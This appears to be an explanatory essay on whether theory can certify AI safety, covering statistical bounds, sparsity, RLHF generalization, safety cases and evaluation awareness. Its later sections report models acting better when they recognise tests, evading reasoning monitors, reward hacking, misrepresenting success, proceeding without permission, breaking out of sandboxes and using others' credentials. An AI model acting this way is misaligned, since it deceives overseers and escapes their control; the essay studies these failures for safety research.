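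They use importance sampling to estimate such small probabilities with little computation. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that shifts it towards harmful answers. They then sample from this version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the unsafe version does so once in ten, and every harmful answer is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers.

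In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The estimate is correct on average, but it is not a certificate. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harm that the original does, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Each estimate also covers only one request, and ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

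Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between requests. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, and extrapolate to the most dangerous requests in a much larger deployment. They assume a statistical law for extreme values under which, if *p* is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, −ln *p* falls as a power of *n*.

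For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above e^(−16), about one in nine million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above e^(−8), or 0.03%. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so one request in 10,000 should exceed e^(−4), or 1.8%, and one in 100,000 should exceed e^(−2), or 14%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests would therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 to contain one with an elicitation probability above 14%.

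Jones and colleagues fit the law to the ten highest values in each test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across their tests of the worst request, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for planning but far from a 95% guarantee. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests.

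That assumption and the law of extremes are both simple to state, but neither follows from the test results, so the developer needs another reason to believe them. Jones and colleagues could check the law's forecasts against larger samples. The developer can't check the assumed distribution of future requests this way, because nobody has a sample of them yet.

### The case for explanations

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. One possible model answers "cat" when the image shows a cat. Another answers "cat" when either the image shows a cat or the top-left pixel is yellow, but not both, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two conditions.

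The two models give the same answer on every image with a red corner pixel. If both classify 10,000 held-out images correctly, both get a certificate that their error is at most 0.03%. Their compression bounds would also be almost equal, since the extra rule takes few bits to describe. But when the corner pixel is yellow, one model misclassifies every image while the other still makes no mistakes.

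More images of the old kind would not help. The example is a modern version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which here means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman argued that simplicity does not decide between them, because it depends on which concepts are basic. People who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green". Whether a network learns the right rule therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning which rules its training favours, as well as on the data.

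The same ambiguity occurs in alignment. One model may do what its users want, and another may do so only while it detects supervision. The two can get identical results if every test is supervised. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* says that interpretability should at least be able to tell these models apart. It calls this task "generalization accounting", meaning tracing a model's behaviour on new inputs to the internal structure that produces it.

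A defender of certificates can reply that the developer should test on the right distribution. A held-out test on a few thousand yellow-cornered images would certify the good model and reject the other. This works when the developer can sample the new conditions before release, but not when nobody anticipated the conditions or when testers cannot safely create them, as with real control over a power grid.

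### How much a change of distribution can cost

A certificate can survive some change of distribution if the developer can limit the change. Aaronson and colleagues use a quantity called the weight ratio, which they take from earlier work. They compare training with use, but the same reasoning applies to a held-out test. For a threshold ε, the weight ratio ρ is the smallest value of

(probability of the event in testing) / (probability of the event in use)

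over all events that have a probability of at least ε in use. An event here is any set of inputs, including the set on which the model fails. So if the model's failure rate in use is at least ε, its failure rate in testing is at least ρ times as large. Turning this around, the failure rate in use is at most the larger of ε and the testing rate divided by ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.001, and the developer has shown that the failure rate in testing is at most 0.0001. The failure rate in use could still be 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1. For example, suppose one test image in a thousand has a yellow corner pixel and the rest have a red one, while all images in use have a yellow one, and nothing else differs between testing and use. A classifier that is always right about red-cornered images but wrong about a tenth of the yellow-cornered ones has a failure rate of 0.0001 in testing and 0.1 in use.

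To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million in use with the same ρ, the developer would need to show a failure rate of one in a billion in testing, which takes 3 billion trials without a failure. If yellow corners never occur in testing, ρ is zero and no number of trials is enough.

The weight ratio is pessimistic because it covers every event, including changes that don't affect the model's predictions. The classifier that ignores the corner pixel gets the same useless guarantee as the one that depends on it. An older theory of domain adaptation, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, has a similar weakness. Its bound includes a penalty that grows with how well the class of models can distinguish the two distributions, and a single changed pixel can make that penalty as large as possible.

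### The sparsity theorem

Aaronson and colleagues remove this pessimism by considering only the features that matter. A model is *k*-sparse if its output depends on at most *k* of the *n* input features. They assume that the true rule is *k*-sparse and that the learner chooses among *k*-sparse models. Let *d* be the VC dimension (the capacity) of the models on any fixed set of *k* features. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the theorem needs

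(d + k ln n)/ε

training examples. With high probability over those examples, every *k*-sparse model that fits all of them has an error of at most ε in use, provided that one condition holds. The features used by the learned model or by the true rule must have the same joint distribution in use as in training. All other features may change in any way at all.

The proof relies on the fact that whether the model makes an error depends only on the features that it or the true rule uses. If the joint distribution of those features is the same in deployment as in training, so is the error rate, and the classical bound for the training distribution also holds in deployment.

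The term *k* ln *n* accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, and is only twice as large for a million features as for a thousand.

The condition has to include every feature the learned model uses, even those irrelevant to the truth. In the cat example, the theorem applies to the model that ignores the corner pixel, but it doesn't apply to the XOR model, which uses that pixel, because the pixel's distribution changes. The two models have identical test results, so we can tell which one the theorem covers only if we know which features each uses. We can't learn this from their behaviour on the training distribution, because the corner pixel never varied there.

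If the relevant features do change somewhat, the weight ratio returns, now calculated for those features alone. With a ratio of at least *r*, the learner needs roughly 1/r times as many examples. Aaronson and colleagues also cover tasks on which no model is perfect. The error in use is then at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error that any model in the class can reach, and λ is the lowest total of training error and error in use for any single model. If some model errs on 1% of cases in both settings, this gives at most 3% plus ε when r is 1 and 6% plus ε when r is one half. More data reduces only ε, so this version can't establish a failure rate of one in a million unless some model in the class is nearly perfect.

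Sparsity partly answers Goodman. "Green" depends on one feature, the type of gem, while "grue" also depends on the date. But this takes the features as given, and Goodman's objection was that someone could choose different ones. Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as what we see and hear.

For neural networks, this is relaxed to a few directions in the input space, each of which may mix many features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. The theorem carries over, with the condition now applying to those directions. But the required number of examples grows in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm, even for very simple models with one relevant direction. For inputs with a million coordinates, that is a large increase. The models also have to come from a suitably restricted class, because some classes that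 depend on only one direction can fit any labels.

### An experiment with incomes

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on American census data from 2024. They trained linear classifiers on people in California to predict whether someone's income exceeded $50,000, then tested the classifiers on people in Texas. A penalty on the weights determined how many of the 711 input columns each classifier used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each income group.

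| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A certificate based on California data would be the same for the last two classifiers, but in Texas one is more than nine percentage points better. The classifiers with more columns used more features whose distributions differed between the states. One possible cause of the drop in Texas is that the preprocessing set columns for categories found only in California to zero for every Texan.

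The result agrees with the theorem but does not test it, because Aaronson and colleagues measured how each feature changed separately, whereas the theorem's condition concerns the features' joint distribution. They also don't know which features determine income. They therefore claim only an association between sparsity and performance in the other state. Too much sparsity hurt performance, since the classifier with eight columns did worse in both states than the one with 102.

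### What researchers want from a guarantee

Researchers in singular learning theory make the broadest case for explanations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data. Instruction tuning adds examples of helpful answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adds people's preferences. The data shape the structure inside the model, which determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Developers control only the data, and they mostly observe the model's behavior rather than its internal structure.

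They also argue that perfect data might not be enough. Suppose the aligned behaviour fits the data best, but needs a complicated model to cover all the exceptions in human values. A simpler model might follow a shortcut that works in most cases. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner can prefer the simpler solution, despite its higher loss, until it has seen enough data. If the simpler solution is misaligned, the learner is misaligned until then.

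Gradient descent need not behave like a Bayesian learner, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which it resembled one. Small transformers learning a regression task first approached a simpler solution, then moved to a more complicated one that fitted better. The simpler solution was the one that generalized, so the experiment supports the claim that simpler solutions are learned first, but not the claim that simplicity favours misalignment.

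This argument also counts against using compression bounds as certificates. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that pruning and quantization, which reduce a model's complexity but somewhat worsen its performance, could make shortcuts more likely. These same changes tighten compression bounds. A compressed model could therefore have a better certificate for its average loss while handling rare moral exceptions worse.

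Still, a shortcut with a higher loss differs from the aligned model somewhere in the training distribution, so enough well-chosen tests could in principle find it. The case for looking inside the model is much stronger when two models agree on the whole distribution, like the two cat classifiers, because no test on that distribution can tell them apart.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that practical experience will be enough to align AI, as it has been for making AI more capable. They answer that engineers improved steam engines by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary for safety. The talk adds that after a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics was complete.

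The history supports both aims. A pressure test is a certificate for one boiler, and the committee could recommend it without a theory. But it covers only the conditions tested, and engineers needed theory to understand what would happen at pressures and temperatures they had not tried. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the understanding needed for safe AI may be intractable.

Another research programme also treats alignment as a problem of generalization, but requires less of the model. Its supporters think that changes of distribution are inevitable and that the training data sometimes can't settle what the model should do when they occur. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't know whether it is allowed to break a vase that now stands there. Supporters therefore want systems that recognize unfamiliar situations and then ask for help, stop,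 or choose a safe default. Theorists have proved that some idealized learners that can consult a mentor approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often.

The guarantee can now allow a system to be ignorant, as long as the system notices when it is. Suppose one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar, the system would do harm in all of them if it didn't ask for help, and its detector misses 1% of them. Unfamiliar situations would then lead to harm in one situation in 100,000. But the 1% was measured on unfamiliar situations that someone thought to test, and it may not hold for others. A misaligned system might also choose not to ask for help. The programme's supporters accept this, and want to build caution into training rather than add it afterwards as a way to catch hostile systems.

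Other alignment researchers want a worst-case guarantee, which would rule out catastrophic behaviour on every input, or at least on every input that could plausibly occur. They worry that a system might behave well until it receives an input on which a wrong answer would be disastrous. Such inputs might make up one in a trillion of the test distribution, so random trials would almost certainly miss them, but an attacker who knew one could use it at will.

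No one can test a language model on every input, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens. A worst-case proof would have to use the model's structure to cover whole groups of inputs at once, as the compact proofs did for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. This kind of certificate therefore also requires an explanation of the particular model, rather than of the training method.

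### Using an explanation to support a certificate

The sparsity theorem suggests how the two aims could work together in a less demanding guarantee. The developer measures the model's failure rate in tests and uses an explanation of the model to identify the features that affect its behaviour. During use, the developer monitors those features and bounds the failure rate by the rate measured in tests divided by the features' weight ratio.

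Suppose 3 million trials without a failure have shown that the failure rate in testing is at most one in a million. If the weight ratio over all features is 0.001, the developer can guarantee only that the failure rate in use is at most one in a thousand. If an explanation shows that the model and the correct behaviour depend on only a few features, and the weight ratio over those features is 0.5, the bound falls to two in a million without any more trials.

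The explanation has to be about the model that will be deployed. An account of why gradient descent usually prefers sparse models would be some evidence that this model doesn't use the corner pixel, but its training run could still be an exception, as in the case for certificates.

A mistaken explanation could also do far more harm than good. If there is a 1% chance that the model uses a feature the explanation left out and that this makes it fail every time in use, the overall probability of failure is about 1%, and the one-in-a-million figure from the trials barely changes it. Anyone who relies on the combined guarantee needs at least as much confidence in the explanation as in the certificate.

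Experiments can provide some of that confidence. If an explanation implies that a model ignores the corner pixel, the developer can change the pixel and check whether any answer changes. This test needs no correct labels and no judge of harm, so it takes much less work than an ordinary trial. The developer could change each of a million features separately, but there are 500 billion pairs alone, so the explanation has to narrow down which combinations to test.

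Finally, the theorem's condition depends on which features determine the right answer as well as which features the model uses. A medical assistant might ignore whether a patient is pregnant because no patient in its tests was pregnant. An explanation of the model could correctly show that it ignores pregnancy, and the experiments would confirm this, but the assistant would still give dangerous advice to a pregnant patient. To rule this out, the developer needs to know what makes an answer harmful, and that knowledge has to come from medicine rather than from the network.

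## Why do critics say that current theory delivers neither for frontier systems?

A developer that wants to support a certificate with an explanation needs both for the model it will release. Critics say that theorists can supply neither for frontier systems, the most capable current models. Better results than those published so far would answer some of the criticisms, but others would apply to any result of the same kind.

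### Certificates for stand-ins

Bounds for large language models usually cover a substitute for the model people use, such as a quantized version or a model trained to imitate it. The substitute can behave differently from the original on rare inputs, which may cause the worst harm.

Two results from 2026 weaken this criticism. Zhu and colleagues certified student models that kept most of their teachers' accuracy, and Lamb and colleagues certified safety judges in the form a developer would deploy. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, but the theorems would apply to a larger one. A developer can also close the gap by releasing the certified substitute, with some loss in performance. A certificate computed from held-out data needs no substitute, so the criticism applies only to bounds computed from training data.

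### Loss is not conduct

A model with low log loss on fraudulent emails predicts them accurately, so it can probably write them too. A bound on the loss therefore does not limit harmful behavior.

Safety rules may still use the log loss. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and wants to base them on perplexity and other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. Guaranteeing that a model predicts no better than allowed requires a lower bound on its loss, but the compression bound gives an upper bound. Held-out text could bound the loss from both sides, but OpenAI computes its published values with internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity misses the gains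 a model makes by reasoning step by step.

Theorists can replace the log loss with a score of 1 for each response a judge finds harmful and 0 otherwise, and the same theorems apply. But the penalty is large. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with an update of only 80 bits, the smallest that Lamb and colleagues used, and sees no harmful response on any training example. The compression penalty for an error-free model on n training examples is (80 ln 2 + ln 20)/n at 95% confidence. To certify a rate of one in a million, the developer would need about 58 million examples, compared with 3 million held-out trials for the same guarantee.

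### Bounds for learning from human feedback

Developers often shape a model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model, which theorists call the policy, to produce responses with high predicted reward. A penalty on the policy's KL divergence from an earlier version, the reference model, keeps it from changing too much.

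In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the gap between the score a developer measures for a policy and the policy's true score. The measured score is the average predicted reward minus β times the average log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Developers usually clip this log ratio between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the average. The true score uses the true reward and the unclipped log ratio. The gap has three sources.

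The sampling error comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. For a fixed policy, *n* prompts and *K* responses to each, it is at most

(1 + 2βτ) · ( √( ln(4/δ) / 2n ) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2nK ) ).

With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and 95% confidence, the error bound is 0.044 for rewards between 0 and 1. Extra responses reduce only the second root, so the bound cannot fall below 0.030 without more prompts. Because a trained policy depends on the data, Tang and colleagues use PAC-Bayes tools to cover it.

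Clipping changes the objective, which adds an error that more data does not remove. Raising the threshold τ reduces this error but increases the sampling error by widening the range of the scores, so the best threshold balances the two.

The remaining source is the reward model. Tang and colleagues show that it contributes at most C√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error over its training distribution. The coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. It is the root mean square of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the training distribution, averaged over the training distribution.

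Suppose the reward model is exactly right about 99% of the responses in its training distribution, but gives the other 1% a reward of 1 when they deserve 0. Then L is 0.01 and √L is 0.1. If reinforcement learning moves the policy entirely onto that 1%, C is 10 and the bound is 1, the largest possible error. The actual error is also 1, since every response now gets a reward of 1 but deserves 0. The bound therefore explains how harder optimization in RLHF, by raising C, can turn a small average error in the reward model into a complete failure.

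The theorem is much weaker as a certificate. It assumes that L is bounded, which is always true when both rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its guarantee is useful only if L is small. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that L typically can't be determined from preference labels, because people say which of two responses they prefer, not how good each one is. The theorem also assumes that C is finite, but C can still be enormous for long responses. If tokens were independent and the average squared probability ratio were only 1.05 per token, C would be about 131 for a 200-token response.

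A concurrent analysis from January 2026 assumed that the reward model is linear, an assumption Tang and colleagues don't need. Both results concern average scores, so a catastrophic response once in a million attempts would lower the true score by about a millionth, far less than the sampling error in the example.

A better theorem could shrink the sampling and clipping terms, but any guarantee that relies on an imperfect judge of conduct would still include the judge's errors. A developer can measure those errors by having experts recheck a random sample of judgments, if the experts can recognize the harm.

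### Agents in changing environments

Bounds assume a fixed distribution, and critics object that an agent acts in a world that changes, partly through its own actions. OpenAI met this problem in 2026 during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model that persists at a task has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so tests made of short tasks represent its work poorly.

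A developer can treat a whole task, including everything the agent does in it, as one example from the fixed distribution. If tasks arrive independently from the same source, the held-out bound covers the agent's failure rate per task, however much its early actions affect what it sees later in the task. The bound no longer applies when tasks affect one another, as when several agents edit the same code.

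A weaker guarantee holds even then. Suppose a fixed model carries out *n* tasks, each of which may depend on everything that happened before. Each task has some probability of failure given that history. By Azuma's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of these probabilities is at most the observed failure rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). This holds however the environment changes, but it covers only the tasks already done, and the next one may come from conditions that none of them shared.

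No statistical result can remove that limit without an assumption that connects the past to the future. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues gives an example of such an assumption, but somebody still has to justify it for the system in question.

Developers can make their tests more like real use. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures of its long-running model and found that better results on them were associated with safer behaviour when the model returned to production. This is encouraging, but the evaluations were based on failures that had already happened. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* illustrates the remaining risk with a model that builds a company's security systems. Even if the test is realistic enough that the model believes the work is real, it may predict the model's behaviour poorly because the job the model later gets is different.

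### Training data that outsiders don't have

People outside the company that trained a frontier model usually can't compute a training-data certificate for it or check whether a supposedly fresh test set was in its training data. This problem comes more from secrecy than from the theory. The token-level bounds for LLaMA2 didn't require knowing that model's training data, and a held-out certificate requires only new examples and permission to run the model.

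Access has also begun to widen. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research and METR, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, which studies how AI agents behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of the published report may therefore have to accept a certificate without seeing the data that support it.

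### Equal loss, different behaviour

The main criticism of explanations is that they are meant to show only why a trained model has a low loss on new data, but models with the same loss can behave differently.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues make this case in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024). After the random-label experiment, theorists studied the interpolation regime, in which many models fit the training data perfectly, and tried to explain why training finds one that also does well on test data. Reizinger and colleagues argue that large language models belong in the saturation regime, in which many models also reach the lowest possible test loss, so a theory has to explain which of these models training finds. They give three examples.

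In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which are defined by two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* follows a *b*. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model can still obey the first by adding two *b*s. Such prompts have probability zero in training, so the loss does not depend on how the model completes them.

Averaged over 20 training runs, the trained networks satisfied the first rule on 43.7% of rule-breaking prompts of eight letters, while untrained networks never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra objective, one that rewarded extending the rule and one that worked against it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, so a certificate computed from test strings would be the same for each, but the two new models differed widely in how often they extended the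 rule.

**Prompts that almost never occur.** The second example uses prompts that are very unlikely but possible, which addresses the objection that hardly any text has a probability of exactly zero. It concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Earlier work had proved that a model trained on a particular kind of synthetic text acquires this ability if it matches the text distribution exactly. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model that matches the distribution almost exactly but lacks the ability. It gives the same probabilities as the first except after a few long prompts made up of examples, where it swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

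Suppose such prompts have a total probability of one in a million and the two answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%. Swapping the two probabilities raises the expected loss by 0.3 ln 2 nats on those prompts, or about 0.0000002 nats per text on average. The best certified gap for a billion-parameter language model was about 0.7 nats per token. No certificate of that kind could detect the difference, even if it were thousands of times tighter.

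Two settings of a model's weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights, *u* and *v*. Its slope is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. But gradient descent changes the slope at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second model would initially adapt to a new target about 50 times as fast, and no test of the models' predictions before that training could reveal the difference. This matters for alignment because developers usually try to instil good behaviour by training a finished base model further.

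The examples are a problem for any certificate, existing or future, that uses only the loss on the training distribution. They don't rule out an explanation, because Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to the network's inductive bias, and a theory of that bias could in principle predict the figure. The preference for simple solutions that Wilson describes suggests why a network might extend a simple rule at all, but not why it does so in 43.7% of cases instead of 5% or 95%. The sparsity theorem and singular learning theory have since addressed related questions, but neither has produced a prediction of how a frontier model will resolve a case that its training data leave open.

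So developers have to test a model to find out how it behaves. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model in new reinforcement learning runs, so it evidently expects the outcome to depend on details of the later training. No theory yet predicts how those details affect the outcome.

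Rates of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, also differ widely between companies' models. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, they ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The models also differ in capability and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect that Reizinger and colleagues describe, but a useful theory would have to account for differences this large.

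### Did the theory ever arrive?

The sequel to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) argues that researchers never found the explanation they sought after the random-label experiment. Its main evidence is the failures that Nagarajan and Kolter found in norm-based bounds and in uniform convergence itself.

The critic concludes from these results that a successful explanation would have to depend much more closely on the data and the training algorithm, and give up worst-case analysis over a whole class of models. It would also have to deal with the fine irregularities that training leaves around individual examples while still capturing the large-scale regularity that makes the model accurate. He writes that, almost a decade after the random-label experiment, nobody has such an explanation.

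One commenter replied that Wilson's account is very convincing. It meets some of the critic's demands, because a compression bound depends on the model that training produced. But the critic also asked for an account of what training does, and Wilson can only conjecture why that model is compressible.

The two sides also disagree less than the titles suggest. The critic uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by gradient descent, with bounds that explain how they perform in practice. Learning curves, singular learning theory and learning mechanics mostly fall outside that definition. He claims only that this one programme has failed so far, and he invites readers to prove him wrong. He does not argue that an explanation is impossible.

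### What developers rely on instead

Without a certificate or an explanation that covers a frontier model, developers have turned to safety cases, which come from other safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a set of safety case sketches for AI systems, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is "probably infeasible", but that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound would resemble a certificate but would be supported by many kinds of evidence.

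In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

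- **Alignment training** aims to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Developers should clean their training tasks with the help of AI agents and human reviewers, and penalize models that exploit flaws in them. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because otherwise training could teach the model to hide its intentions there.
- **Containment** limits what a model can reach. Developers should let checkpoints from the training run attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, so that they can find and close gaps.
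- **Monitoring** should catch misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Tamper-proof records should let investigators reconstruct an incident later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. These safeguards reflect how little OpenAI can infer from a model's training. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the document says this incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

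A good sandbox makes some claims about generalization unnecessary, since a model that can't reach the internet can't do harm there. But the claim that the sandbox will hold is itself a generalization from past attacks, and the next model may be better at attacking. Developers also deliberately loosen containment when people start using the model for real work. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls then become more important, so developers again need evidence about the model's own behaviour.

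Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests did not elicit it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would have detected the reasoning behind it. The first claim, about the training process, comes closest to an explanation. The second and third are statistical. If a model completes 100,000 independent internal tasks without an attempt, the rate on such tasks is below about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, but only if the fourth claim is true and monitors would have noticed every attempt.

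### Tests that models recognize

The second claim assumes that behaviour in tests is a fair sample of behaviour in use. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real work, can violate this assumption even when the tasks look the same to the tester.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real use for a test, its failure rate is 0.2% in testing and 0.9% in use. The weight ratio for the event "the model takes the situation to be real" is 0.2/0.9, so a certificate based on the tests would have to allow for a failure rate in use 4.5 times the rate in testing. If the model recognizes every test, the ratio is zero, and even unlimited testing guarantees nothing about use.

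Models now often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI in 2025 on reducing scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. Its head, Hobbhahn (2025), says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour, so the tests had made the models look safer than they were.

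For Anthropic's more recent figures, its investigators use interpretability tools to judge whether a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which readers need in order to correct the test results.

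Comparisons of test behaviour with real use supply part of what is missing. The first results come from Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. Surprisingly, every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated.

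A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this experimentally. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

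Taken at face value, these tests exaggerate the danger, so a certificate based on them would err on the safe side. But nobody knew the direction of the error before measuring it, the real and test cases match only approximately, and other models behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. A correction estimated on the older model would have been badly wrong for the newer one.

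Counting how often models mention being tested may also miss much of the problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies models that adjust to a test without mentioning it, and monitors of the written output would systematically overlook these cases. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

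Developers can try to make tests more realistic or suppress models' awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses both remedies. Developers can also sample real use, where there is no artificial scenario for a model to detect. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of misrepresenting success in another 2% or so. If the sessions were independent and the detector made no mistakes, a Chernoff bound would put the rate of each behaviour in that traffic at no more than about 2.4%, with 95% confidence.

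Evidence from real use is also limited. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, points out that rare failures may take a long time to appear, that monitors miss some failures, and that others are too serious to risk. To find such failures, the company gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records. Such an audit can prove that a failure is possible, but its success rate does not estimate how often the failure would occur in use, because the auditor picks situations to provoke failure.
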